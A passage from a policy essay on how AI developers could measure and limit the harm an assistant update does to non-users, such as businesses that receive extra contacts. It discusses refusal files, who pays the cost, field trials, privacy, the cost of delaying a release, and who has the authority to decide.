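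Anthropic already gives website operators something similar. Its web crawler, which collects training data, identifies itself to them and follows the instructions in a standard file on each site about what it may copy. A business could use a comparable file to state how many contacts it accepts from assistants, and at what hours. Complaints and refusals help developers find problems they had not thought of, but they are a poor measure of how large a harm is, because few people will write to a company about losing two minutes.

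Finally, someone has to pay for the harm that remains. At $30 an hour, a two-minute contact costs a business $1, so the three extra contacts cost $3 per task. If users value their time at $20 an hour, the update is worth an average of 40 cents per task to them. A developer that had to pay the businesses, or pass the charge on to its users, would drop the update. Naming the payer is therefore a useful test even if no money changes hands. Actual payments would lead some people to set up fake businesses to collect the $1 per contact. For small harms, a limit on contacts is probably cheaper to run than a payment scheme.

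Each step has some precedent, but most are untested for an AI assistant, and so is the procedure as a whole.

| Step | Precedent | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| List who is affected | Environmental reviews, Canada's questionnaire | Listing the non-users of an assistant that can do almost any task |
| Record outcomes outside the product | Air sensors in the study of New York's toll | Measuring the time an assistant takes from strangers |
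| Randomize by area or period | Google's ten-city trial | Cases in which the people affected change their behavior |
| Report losses by group | County figures in the study of data centers' health costs | Using such figures to decide on a release |
| Set a stopping rule | Clinical trials, thresholds for dangerous capabilities | A rule based on everyday harm to outsiders |
| Open a complaint channel | Deadlines for removing intimate images, instructions to web crawlers | Tracing one agent's message and refusing the next |
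| Name who pays | Fuel taxes, tolls, Microsoft's pledge on power costs | A charge for each contact |

### When outsiders gain too

Some businesses would welcome the extra contacts. If an assistant that calls five plumbers finds one with a free afternoon, that plumber gains a job, and a review has to count that benefit. In the example, the businesses and users together would break even if each additional success brought businesses the equivalent of two hours of staff time. That is plausible for a kitchen fitter but probably not for a hairdresser.

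Only new business counts toward that figure, because a booking that moves from one plumber to another is mostly a transfer. The gains and losses also fall on different firms, since at most one of the five gets the job and the others have answered without getting work. A refusal file would let businesses that expect to gain accept more contacts than those that don't, so the developer could learn from their choices instead of guessing.

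### Small losses, and data about strangers

In the example, losses of two minutes each add up to 10,000 hours every day, and the developer's own logs record the number of contacts. This weakens another objection, that two minutes is too little to bother about. The objection is much stronger for effects that leave no such record. If assistants gradually make people less willing to answer the phone, or fill review sites with similar prose, the change may take years and involve every company's products, so comparing two groups of cities for a month would reveal little of it. The procedure suits harms that arrive through something countable, such as a message, a car or a tonne of pollution. A developer should not treat a result that shows no harm as proof that the slower harms are absent.

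Measuring harm to non-users also means collecting data about them, which can itself harm them. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping track of which information belongs to which person may lead a company to store more about people whose involvement would otherwise have been brief. A developer that recorded every call to time it would have this problem. It could avoid most of it by keeping only the length of each call, grouping results by city and type of business, and using paid volunteers for anything more detailed. A complaint needs the reference number of the contact but no name. Privacy is harder to protect when the harm concerns private life, as with Grok's edited images, because investigators may have to look at the material to judge it.

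### The cost of waiting

Reviews delay useful updates as well as harmful ones. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and released the next version ten weeks later, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). A four-week test would take up 40% of that time.

In the example, if the extra contacts took up none of businesses' time, each day of delay would lose users 2,000 hours. If each contact took two minutes of a business's time, each day of delay would prevent a net loss of 8,000 hours. On these figures, the developer should wait if it thinks the chance of the second case is above one in five. Testing the update in some cities would also lose users less time than a full delay, since users in those cities would get it immediately.

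Few updates need the whole procedure. A developer could run the old and new versions on the same simulated tasks and count how often each one contacts, pays or reports another person, or publishes something about them. This takes hours, and an update that leaves the counts unchanged could skip the field test unless there was another reason for concern. Google (2026) says it already tests its products, including agents, as well as its models against its own policies, so it could add these counts to that testing. The counts would miss updates that make each contact longer or more misleading without changing the number of contacts, so it would help to also check a sample of the contacts.

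A company that delays an update may lose users to a rival that ships a similar one, and the businesses then get the calls anyway. This is a stronger reason for a common rule, or at least a refusal file that every assistant follows, than it is for not measuring.

### Who may decide

The hardest objection is that a developer has no authority to trade one group's time for another's, which it does when it approves an update because users gain more than others lose. It may even have a duty to put its users first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes. The paper mainly criticizes developers that put their own interest in keeping people engaged ahead of users' interests. But a company that took such a duty literally could claim that it must make the fifth call whenever that helps the user.

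Human professions, however, limit loyalty to clients. A lawyer may not deceive the other side, and an estate agent who rang the same homeowner 40 times a day could not excuse it by pointing to an eager buyer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that when a platform is large enough, acting in the best interests of all users may come close to acting in the interest of society. Many receptionists use assistants themselves, so an update that saves one user 30 minutes but wastes 150 minutes of other people's time may leave users worse off as a group. This argument weakens as the people affected differ more from the product's users. It would give little protection to a village below a motorway or a woman whose photograph a stranger has edited.

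A developer that declines to measure the harm is still making the choice, because leaving the harm out counts it as zero, as with the health values EPA dropped. The objection is right, though, that a positive total does not settle whether the release is fair. If each contact took 20 seconds, the example would show a net gain of about 330 hours a day, but the businesses would still lose nearly 1,700 hours a day without having agreed to it.

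A developer can respect this by treating the total as necessary but not sufficient. It can set a maximum loss for any one group, let businesses refuse, and publish its figures so that regulators and the people affected can dispute them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* recommends audit trails that independent reviewers can check for decisions affecting users. These could also cover decisions affecting non-users. When losses are small and reversible, such as a few minutes on the phone, those limits may be enough for a company to proceed on its own judgment. When losses are serious or hard to reverse, or the people affected have no practical way to refuse, a public authority should set the limit, as the French and Austrian laws let local authorities do for roads.
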